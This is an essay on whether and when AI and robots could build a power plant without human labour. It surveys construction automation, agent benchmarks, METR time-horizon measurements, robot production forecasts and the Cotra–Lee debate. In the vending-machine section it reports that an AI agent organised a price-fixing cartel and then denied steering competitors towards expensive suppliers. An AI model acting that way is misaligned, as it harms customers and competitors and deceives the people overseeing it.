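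The closest thing to a job done mostly by machines is at the Naruse Dam in northern Japan. *A4CSEL*, by the Kajima, Maeda, Takenaka Civil Engineering Joint Venture, explains that the builders use autonomous machines, which people oversee from a control room. BTW Media's *Unmanned wonders* reports that three people 400 kilometres away can control 20 heavy machines, which run for up to 70 hours, stopping only to refuel. The full team must be larger, since runs that long require shifts, but far fewer people are needed to drive the machines than before. The machines do earthworks on a site that people surveyed and designed, and nobody has reported similar results for a whole dam, let alone a power station.

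### Which stages still depend on people?

There is no documented case of AI doing all the work in any stage of a power-plant project. The table therefore also includes single tasks that machines do without a human operator, even if people set up or supervise the task.

| Stage | AI or robot assistance | Any task without a human operator |
|---|---|---|
| Site and money | No clear public case | None |
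| Permits | Drafting applications; summarising and checking them | A first draft of one chapter, which an expert then checked |
| Grid connection | Picking out parts of applications for review | None |
| Design | Generating engineering and safety reports, in pilot projects | None |
| Procurement | No clear public case | None |
| Construction | Placing panels, driving piles, drilling rock and moving earth | Driving piles and moving earth, between visits to refuel |
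| Commissioning and handover | No clear public case | None |

The stages with no clear case may still involve some AI. People probably use AI in offices more widely than the public record shows, since a bank has little reason to announce that it used a chatbot to read a loan contract, and engineers can use AI to write a test procedure without telling anyone. Robots probably perform worse on an average building site than the public record suggests, because their makers have good reason to publicise their best results.

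## How does AI do when a real task is left to it?

Nobody has left an AI to build a power plant, but researchers and companies have given AI smaller jobs, such as running a shop or doing an afternoon's worth of programming. People set the goal and then mostly don't intervene, so the results are better evidence of how well AI works on its own than any plant people have built with its help.

### Running a shop

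In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs, an AI agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year without human help. The job, as described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, includes ordering stock, setting prices and haggling with suppliers. Some suppliers are dishonest, some deliveries never arrive, and customers demand refunds. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

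Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running a vending machine, turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. In a later test with three competing machines, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That is about 18% of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could make. The comparison is rough, because Opus 5 had rivals on the same street and the human figure is an estimate.

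Some of the mistakes were ones a new shopkeeper might make. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before agreeing what it was buying, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. Worse, some of the successes involved misconduct. Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel and later denied having steered its competitors towards expensive suppliers. A test scored only on the final balance does not penalise this, just as a power-plant test scored only on metered electricity output would not penalise a forged permit.

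Real shops have gone less well than simulated ones. In Anthropic's Project Vend, which began in 2025, Claude ran a small shop in the company's office, choosing the stock and setting the prices while people did the physical work, such as filling the shelves. The first version lost money. In December 2025, Anthropic and the Wall Street Journal tried again with a kiosk in the newspaper's offices, where one AI agent ran the business and another acted as its chief executive. The agents started with $1,000. Futurism reports that they ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business.

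Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of physical retail. One of them, Mona, has made 44,000 Swedish kronor (a few thousand dollars) in sales and closed business deals, according to Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*. The sales figure doesn't show whether the shop made a profit.

### Freelance and office work

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, tests AI on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture and animation. An agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept it in place of the freelancer's version. At launch, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects. That figure is over a year old and predates all current models, so it is only a starting point for judging them.

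It is also hard to say what makes a freelance job difficult for AI. In SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it. Thomas Kwa of METR mentions this result in a January 2026 note. He would have expected price to rise with the hours an engineer needs, and doesn't know why it didn't predict success.

OpenAI's GDPval covers a wider range of professions. A model has to produce something a professional would hand over, such as a report or a spreadsheet, and experts in that profession compare it with a human's version without knowing which is which. In the first round in September 2025, the experts rated the best model's work as good as or better than the human's in just under half of the comparisons.

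OpenAI now uses a successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. The models are still improving at such work, but the gain doesn't measure how often a client could use the result without changes.

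AA-AnalystAgent, a test of financial analysis, gives a better idea of reliability. A model answers questions from real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spends on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. This scoring is strict enough that a model with an independent 91% chance of getting each question right on each attempt would score only about 62% (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62).

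In all of these tests, someone has already found a client, agreed on what the client wants and collected the files. A developer planning a power plant would have to do much of that before there was a task to hand over.

### Research inside the AI companies

AI companies have the strongest models and plenty of reason to use them, so their own offices are a good place to look for work that AI does alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often its agents finished research tasks without human help:

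| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the type of work, and monitoring seems much easier to hand over to agents than building. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves a model to its users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* also reports 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure.

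Because these were real tasks, the figures are more relevant to a power plant than most benchmark scores, but they are also harder to interpret. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The success rate would rise even with the same model if researchers stopped delegating tasks it couldn't do, and would understate the model's improvement if they started delegating harder ones.

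People still supplied most of the ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, the researchers in charge of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One said the main idea was their own but only started to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers also complained of sloppy output that they had to check closely before using at scale.

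OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The question resembles the comparison behind Cotra's idea of parity, the point at which researchers would rather lose all their human colleagues than the agents.

METR studied the same question at Anthropic from August to October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 key staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, improvement was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

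METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On a simple reading, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old rate without AI, instead of twice, so removing the AI would slow it by about 40%. Removing the people would probably slow it far more. Staff told METR that AI mostly assisted human researchers and made few fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that these would soon matter more.

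Employees' own estimates were much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence.

Outsiders can check only part of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The index may also exaggerate the improvement, because it consists of tasks that are easy to check.

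AI does worse when nobody can say in advance what a good answer looks like. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from August 2026, describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer each question and write a paper. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

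The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but abandoned them after tests on poor data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. They mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers, who knew that an AI had written them, may have favored the approach they would have taken themselves. Still, giving up early would be a serious fault in a power plant developer whose first site falls through.

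### How METR measures the length of a task

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes with a given probability, usually 50%. It puts tasks of very different sizes on one scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method.

METR first pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, which gives less weight to unusually slow attempts than an ordinary average. An AI agent then tries each task six times without human help. METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the agent's success rate, with task length on a logarithmic scale. The curve falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones.

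The curve has two parameters. One is *h*, the length at which the AI succeeds half the time, and the other is β, which determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ *h*)^β)

When the task length equals *h*, the formula gives 1 ÷ 2, or 50%. Turning it round gives the horizon for any other success rate *p*, in the form that METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) uses:

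horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

In early 2025, the best model had a horizon of about an hour at 50% success and about 15 minutes at 80%, which corresponds to a β of 1. On that curve, it would succeed at a third of two-hour tasks and a fifth of four-hour tasks. Its horizon at 99% would be 36 seconds.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, not how long it can work by itself. The AI usually finishes much sooner than a person would. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

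### What is the horizon now?

Horizons have grown so fast that METR can no longer measure the longest ones. In January 2026, its suite had 228 tasks, only 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those 31 and estimated the length of the rest, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of five to 66 hours.

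In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from the newsletter fasterplease, describes the model as having reached the upper limit of what METR could measure, at roughly 16 hours. Anthropic and OpenAI have released several stronger models since, so 16 hours is best treated as a minimum. Early in the year, Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed in Planned Obsolescence that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026.

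Extending the suite would be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist labour and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

OpenAI's report suggests a much shorter horizon on real work. Its agents succeeded at 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, so the 50% point on those tasks was probably around two or three hours, even though OpenAI used newer models than the one METR measured at 16 hours. The two figures differ in many ways, including who chose the tasks and who judged the results. But a gap in this direction is unsurprising, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can grade them, while what a researcher does in an afternoon depends on months of earlier work.

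Automatic grading also makes AI look better than it is. METR reports in its *Notes* that the people who maintain software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark.

### How much the horizon varies

The result can vary greatly with the choice of subject. Epoch AI cites an exercise in which Tamay Besiroglu applied a similar method to chess. He found that computers would already have had time horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s, but nobody would have inferred that they could do a day's office work.

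Kwa's note reports much shorter horizons for two other kinds of task. When METR applied its method to visual computer use, such as finding and clicking the right button on a screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because the models saw poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, while Opus 4.5, another Claude model of that period, had a horizon of nearly five hours for software.

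The coffee figure is almost a year old, and AI has since become better at controlling robots. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for its predecessor. Anthropic also showed the model controlling real robots as they solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap, as Mowshowitz relays in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. These tasks are still done at a table and take minutes at most.

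Factory work is a harder test. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Whether 96% is good enough depends on how serious the failures are. A robot with that success rate would install about 76,000 of a one-gigawatt solar farm's 1.9 million panels incorrectly. If a person could fix each one in five minutes, the repairs would take only about three person-years, but the same failure rate in a reactor's welds would be a disaster.

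### From 16 hours to a power plant

Building a gigawatt of gas capacity takes at most 20 million hours of labour, and the Vogtle nuclear plant took about 67 million per gigawatt. To reach even the gas figure, the horizon would have to grow from 16 hours to 20 million, a factor of 1.25 million. If the trend continued, that would take about 20 doublings (2²⁰ ≈ 1.05 million).

How long that would take depends on how quickly horizons double. METR first estimated that they double every seven months, but in January 2026 it put the doubling time since 2023 at about 4.3 months. The table uses both rates, starting from either the 16 hours at the edge of METR's range or Cotra's guess of 100 hours.

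| Starting horizon | Project | Doublings | Years, doubling every 4.3 months | Years, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | Gas, 20 million hours | 20.3 | 7.3 | 11.8 |
| 16 hours | Vogtle, 67 million hours | 22.0 | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| 100 hours | Gas, 20 million hours | 17.6 | 6.3 | 10.3 |
| 100 hours | Vogtle, 67 million hours | 19.4 | 6.9 | 11.3 |

Counted from 2026, these dates run from about 2033 to 2039. They look close together because, with repeated doubling, even large errors in the inputs change the dates little. Vogtle took more than three times as much labour as the upper limit for gas, but that adds less than two doublings. The slower trend delays the result by only four or five years.

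*METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months. Companies have been rapidly increasing the share of computing they use for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. That share can't keep rising forever, so the paper projects that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027.

### Why the extrapolation fails

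A bigger problem is that the person-years needed to build a power plant don't measure task length as METR defines it. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since different people could solve them separately. Much of the work of building a power plant can be divided in the same way. Placing one solar panel by hand takes less than five minutes, and a robot that could do it reliably in any conditions could place all the panels on a solar farm.

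One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring a task by the calendar time a large team would need. The EIA allows three years for a gas plant, which is about 6,000 working hours for one person. Going from 16 hours to 6,000 takes fewer than nine doublings, or about three years at the faster pace, instead of 20 doublings and seven years. But calendar time overstates a task's difficulty, because some of it is spent waiting for concrete to set or a turbine to arrive.

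None of METR's tasks involves going back and forth with a human, either. Kwa says that, as a result, there is no right answer to what a three-year horizon would mean. It could mean that an AI can do a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job by itself. Building a power plant consists largely of dealing with landowners, lenders, inspectors and the grid operator.

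Epoch AI points out that AI can write a good email in seconds, yet people still write their own, because the AI doesn't know what they agreed in last week's conversation or whether they want the job on offer. Letting an AI record every meeting would solve part of this problem but create privacy problems. Similarly, an engineer who has dealt with a utility for 20 years knows which objections it will drop, but may never have written that down.

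A 50% success rate is also far too low for much of the work. Kwa notes that some tasks aren't worth automating unless the success rate is at least 98%, especially where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. If the success curve for a model with a 16-hour horizon had the same slope as the one from early 2025, the model would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. METR doesn't publish horizons for such high success rates because measuring them would take about 300 varied tasks of each length, and even a few faulty tasks would spoil the result.

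Finally, the trend describes software work. Nobody has measured a doubling time for construction work, and there is no reason to expect it to be the same. A programming agent can try something, see the error and try again a thousand times in a night, but if a robot drops a transformer, replacing it can take three years. Even if time horizons for physical tasks doubled every 4.3 months, they would start from minutes instead of hours. Going from two minutes to 16 hours would take nearly nine doublings, or a little over three years.

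### Could long projects fall sooner?

Cotra uses the same fact to argue in the opposite direction. If long projects consist of short tasks, an AI may not need a time horizon of thousands of years to complete them.

She observes that longer human work seems easier to divide. Several people couldn't usefully split the job of fixing one bug, because each step depends on the last. A day's programming splits a little better, though the parts keep affecting one another. A month's work often benefits from a written plan and several people working at once, and a project of many person-years practically requires both. Very few long tasks are as hard to divide as fixing a bug. Her possible exception is a mathematician who struggles with one conjecture for a year.

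If this holds generally, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on a project of any size. Some AI agents would manage and divide up the work, others would do the pieces, and all would keep records good enough that none had to understand the whole project. AI agents cost little to run and don't tire of repetitive work, so they could write far more documentation than any human team would tolerate.

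Cotra doubts that this would fully work. People on a large project benefit from a shared sense of its purpose that written tasks don't fully capture, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that sense might take two months. But she thinks it might work surprisingly well for many software projects.

Hindustan Times has since reported that an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code around the clock for eight days. The result starts up on a laptop and has its own drivers, file storage, windows and login screen. This is one project that Anthropic chose to publicise, and a prototype is much easier to build than a system that millions of people rely on. Still, the project is far larger than any task in METR's suite.

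Software work is unusually easy to divide among agents, because each can copy the whole project, change its own part and test the result within minutes. On a building site, crews assemble the parts in one place, often in a fixed order. At Vogtle, some modules had to be installed before others, and better record-keeping would not have changed that.

Dividing a project also helps only if the AI can do every piece. An operating system consists entirely of code, so a good programming agent can do all of it. Building a power plant includes writing design documents, permit applications and schedules, and many of these tasks may already be short enough for today's models. But it also includes tightening bolts, laying cables and welding. If robots can't do one of those physical jobs, a person has to.

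## When might AI build a power plant without people?

Few people have tried to predict when AI could do all the work of building a power plant. The closest forecasts are for self-sufficient AI, which would have to build power plants as well as chips and robots. In a 2026 debate for the magazine Asterisk, Cotra said she thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

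AI could build one power plant before it becomes self-sufficient, because a robot crew that only had to assemble ready-made panels and cables would need just some of the skills that self-sufficiency requires. If the rules also banned human labour in the mines and factories that supply the parts, AI might not be able to build the plant until shortly before it became self-sufficient.

### Cotra's timetable

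Cotra expects AI to automate AI research first. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence in 2026 that AI would probably reach adequacy in AI research, meaning it could make some progress alone, within a couple of years (roughly 2028). Parity, when losing the AI would hurt progress more than losing the people, could take another couple of years (roughly 2030). Supremacy, when people only get in the way, could come a year after that (roughly 2031).

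Cotra expects the same thresholds to be reached later in AI production, a sector that includes mines, chip factories and power plants. She expects research to yield AI that learns new skills, including operating robots and electrical engineering, from far less data than current systems need. After that, she thinks, the main work is to make enough machines and put AI in charge of them. Her forecast for physical production therefore depends heavily on her forecast for AI research.

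She also doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption by more than a couple of years once AI is capable enough. She argues in Planned Obsolescence that the AI industry is lightly regulated and already automates whatever it can, and that AI companies could take over the work of slower suppliers. Her argument is least convincing for power plants, because a reactor needs a federal licence and American projects have recently spent about five years getting connected to the grid. An AI company could avoid that wait by generating power beside its own data centre, but it would still need permits.

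### Do robots lack minds or bodies?

Companies already make thousands of humanoid robots, and Cotra suspects the main reason they aren't very useful is that the AI controlling them isn't good enough. If so, better AI could quickly make existing robots useful. Lee thinks the robots' bodies also fall well short, especially in balance and in handling objects.

Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that robots can't learn from what a human hand feels because engineers don't yet have the sensors to record it. One reply is that robots may not need a human sense of touch. Self-driving cars make up for the limits of cameras with lidar and radar, and a robot hand might similarly combine pressure sensors with infrared.

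Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, has both hardware and software problems. Playtech's *Tesla Optimus se lovește de o problemă neașteptată* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, describes a hand and forearm with more than 100 screws and other small parts. Workers still do much of the assembly manually, and some of the touch sensors have malfunctioned. Optimus can also take days to learn a basic task and may behave unpredictably in situations it hasn't trained for. The problems with the hands support Lee's view, while the slow learning supports Cotra's.

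Other factory humanoids are reliable at simple jobs but slow. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes about a dozen robots that load parts at a Chinese maker of wheel bearings. They succeed over 98% of the time, but they take 35 to 40 seconds per part, while a skilled worker takes about 15. In a year they handled just over 60,000 parts. At 15 seconds each, a skilled worker could load that many in 250 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work.

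UBTech, another Chinese manufacturer, says its Walker S2 robot is 30 to 50% as productive as a person, and it aims to reach 80% by 2027 (Jacobs, *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*). A person has to swap the robot's hands or tools between some tasks.

City News Service does not expect humanoids to take on skilled jobs in car-making, such as welding and assembling wiring, for at least eight years. Building a power plant also requires welding and wiring. If that estimate is right, and no other kind of machine takes over those jobs first, a plant built entirely by robots is unlikely before about 2034, which is still within Cotra's ten years.

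### Wear and repair

Lee also objects that current robots wear out. A robot whose elbow motor fails every week isn't worth buying, however clever it is, whereas a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts.

Lee has been too optimistic about robots before. Six years before the debate, he visited Starship, a company whose wheeled robots deliver lunch at four miles an hour, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that making them reliable and easy to repair took a lot of work, and that the profits were too small to pay for faster growth. He doesn't think they needed a technological breakthrough.

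Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has similarly said that it would make no sense to sell an Optimus robot that breaks down after a few weeks, according to Playtech's *Elon Musk recunoaște că robotul Tesla Optimus are încă probleme serioase* (2026). *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) reports that he hopes to solve the remaining problems with the robot's design, reliability and lifespan by the end of 2027. Tesla has already postponed deliveries to outside customers several times, so this date deserves some scepticism.

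Results from BMW's factory in South Carolina are more encouraging. Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026) reports that a humanoid made by Figure AI spent 11 months there placing parts for welding and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. That is a long run at one task, although it doesn't show how much maintenance the robot needed.

Even if the robots broke often, a developer willing to lose money might manage a one-off demonstration by keeping a warehouse of spares beside the building site. But if people repaired the broken robots, they would still be helping to build the plant.

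### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee argues that people know a great deal they never write down, and gives the example of a chip industry that loses all its staff and takes decades to restart. Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI on those jobs, because automating them is profitable. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do an unfamiliar job badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

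Lee isn't sure that automating a chip factory would be so profitable. He guesses that machines already do most of the routine work and that people are there partly to fix them. Cotra answers that demand for AI chips is already straining TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, so anything that helped it expand would be valuable. Lee agrees that new factories would be valuable, but he thinks the obstacle may be the experts' unwritten knowledge, which is also hard to transfer from Taiwan to America.

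Trial and error would work better for a solar farm than for a nuclear reactor. An AI could ruin its first thousand solar panels and still finish a farm of 1.9 million cheaply. Mistakes in building a reactor are much more expensive, and inexperienced labour was probably the largest source of delay at the Vogtle nuclear plant.

Training robots on real jobs also requires far more data than seems to be available. City News Service says that a general-purpose robot model typically needs tens of millions of hours of real-world interaction, and that only about 500,000 usable hours are available worldwide. Playtech reports that Tesla alone has collected more than 500,000 hours, so the worldwide figure probably leaves out private data. The shortage may not last, because Tesla plans to use 10,000 to 20,000 robots for training. If 10,000 robots each worked 2,000 hours a year, they would produce 20 million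 hours of data annually.

### The last 1% of the work

Even if robots become very good, Lee expects people to keep doing a small share of most physical jobs. A simple machine bolted to the floor may do 90% of a task more cheaply than a humanoid, provided a person sets a box of parts beside it. Companies then have little reason to pay for a robot that can fetch the box. Lee also thinks it is hard to predict how long the final improvements will take. Ten years ago, software from the self-driving taxi company Waymo handled about 99% of cases correctly, but nobody could reliably predict from that when it would reach 99.99%.

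Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining physical jobs at around the same time, much as happened with coding, conversation and essay-writing. Models trained on a very broad range of text learned all three together, whereas programmers had automated arithmetic and chess with separate, specialised methods. The comparison has a weakness, because most of that text already existed, while somebody has to collect the data for robots.

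The robots may not need to match people at everything. Lee accepts that many cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned other machines to suit them, perhaps by giving those machines bigger knobs. A solar manufacturer could similarly make connectors that a crude gripper can close.

Cotra also thinks superintelligent AI might bypass humanoid robots by directing laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee thinks that could take decades. The performance of today's factory robots is weak evidence about this route.

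### How fast could robot production grow?

Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Cotra would extrapolate from robot production once it was doubling steadily, as people do for solar panels and batteries. Lee agrees that manufacturing growth is fairly predictable once it starts, but he doesn't think it has started, because today's humanoids aren't good enough to count.

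Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They warn against relying on this trend because it starts from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing.

Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, counted over 22,000 humanoid robot shipments worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). Other counts for the same period range from 19,100 worldwide (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026) to more than 40,000 from China alone (Global Times, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026).

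Counterpoint counted another 16,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the third quarter. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reports that most of the growth came from places such as theme parks and shops, while robots in factories and warehouses were still at the proof-of-concept stage.

Denain and Rivière also ask what would happen if, at the end of 2027, robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and demand for them soared. New factories would take at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest components would be precision reducers, the gears that convert a motor's speed into the force that moves a joint. Current world output would support only about 500,000 humanoids a year. They conclude that manufacturers could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and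 plausibly 5 to 10 million.

If production reached 10 million a year and then doubled annually, the total would pass 100 million about three years later, around the end of 2033. That date is much closer to Cotra's timetable than to Lee's, but it assumes that the robots become useful by the end of 2027, which is the point in dispute.

A single power plant needs far fewer robots. A gigawatt of solar takes at most 29 million hours of labour. About 2,400 robots could supply that in two years if each worked 6,000 hours a year at human speed. At 40% of human speed, it would take 6,000 robots, which is less than two months' output at the late-2026 rate. The obstacle to building one plant is therefore the robots' ability rather than their number.

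### How fast could industry grow with unlimited robot labour?

Some researchers assume the robots work and ask how quickly they could expand the economy. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, describes three stages: people working under AI direction, fully automated factories, then nanotechnology.

Forethought estimates that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. In its estimate, better workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and people moving from office jobs to manual work would double it again. This probably counts some gains twice, since well-run firms are productive partly because they employ better workers.

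For the second stage, Forethought estimates that the number of robots could at first double about once a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling. In one of its two methods, it assumes that a $100,000 humanoid does $240,000 of work a year, because it works day and night and is twice as productive as the average labourer. The robot would pay for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this to one or two years to allow for building new factories, then shortens it to about a year because AI would replace expensive human planning.

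*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) also estimates a doubling time of roughly a year, but from data on American industry. Binder starts with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. He replaces the human labour with robots and computing, then calculates how fast the whole system could reproduce its own inputs.

In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder looks for the energy system that could copy itself fastest. His main measure is energy payback time, the time a system needs to generate as much energy as it took to build. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy that runs on such panels can't grow faster than the panels can generate the energy needed to make new ones.

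Today's large solar farms take about a year to generate as much energy as it took to build them, and much of their material helps them survive outdoors for decades. Binder's minimal design lasts only one year. It uses very thin panels made with perovskites, light-absorbing materials that manufacturers have not yet combined in this way on a large scale. Building the version with storage and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line takes 0.9 megajoules per watt of average delivered power. A gigawatt would therefore take about 250 million kilowatt-hours to build, which the system would generate in 10.4 days.

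Based on that payback time alone, the system could double in about a week. Including the energy needed to build the factories raises the doubling time to 13 days, and also including delays in making materials and building those factories raises it to 16 days.

| What grows | Main assumptions | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Robots (Forethought) | Today's physical technology, run by abundant AI | About 1 year |
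| Whole economy (Binder) | Today's techniques and energy sources; robot labour; factories at emergency rates | 7 months |
| Whole economy (Binder) | The same, but running on electricity from ordinary solar farms | 17 months |
| Energy supply only (Binder) | Minimal solar design with storage and 1,000 km of transmission | 16 days |

The 16-day figure is a limit set by energy, not a forecast of how soon anyone could build a one-gigawatt plant. Binder assumes abundant robot labour, just-in-time manufacturing and decades of engineering progress. He acknowledges that robots and chips, which have longer supply chains, might limit growth more than energy does.

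Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) complains that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but rarely about how difficult particular technologies would be to build. Binder's solar design is the only public exception Epoch AI knows of. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. The person who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum thinks Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. This also limits the work's use in the debate over dates. Binder's numbers suggest that energy need not delay self-sufficiency by decades if Cotra is right about robots, but they can't be used to check whether she is.

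### The case for a slower pace

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a technology's effects depend on how fast people and organisations change, as well as on what the technology can do. They give the example of electric motors, which took decades to raise productivity because factory owners first had to reorganise their buildings and working methods around them. They also argue that AI has to learn many high-stakes jobs through real-world practice, where safety limits how fast anyone can experiment.

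Regulators want evidence that a method of building power plants is safe before they allow it, and builders can get that evidence only by using the method, probably on small projects first. Even an AI that could already build a reactor might have to spend years showing that its method is safe. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* outlines Binder's reply that competition would make restraint unstable, and that output could double roughly every year even under heavy regulation. That may be true of a world economy in which some countries approve plants quickly, but a developer in Georgia would still need a permit there.

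An older forecast was far more sceptical than Lee. In 2023, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 at 0.4%. They defined it as AI that could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They multiplied the probabilities of ten steps, each conditional on the earlier ones:

- inventing the necessary algorithms (60%);
- getting AI to learn faster than people do (40%);
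- running it for less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work (16%);
- inventing and mass-producing cheap, good robots (60%);
- greatly expanding the production of chips and power (46%);
- avoiding serious delay from regulation (70%), AI itself (90%), war (70%), pandemics (90%) and depressions (95%).

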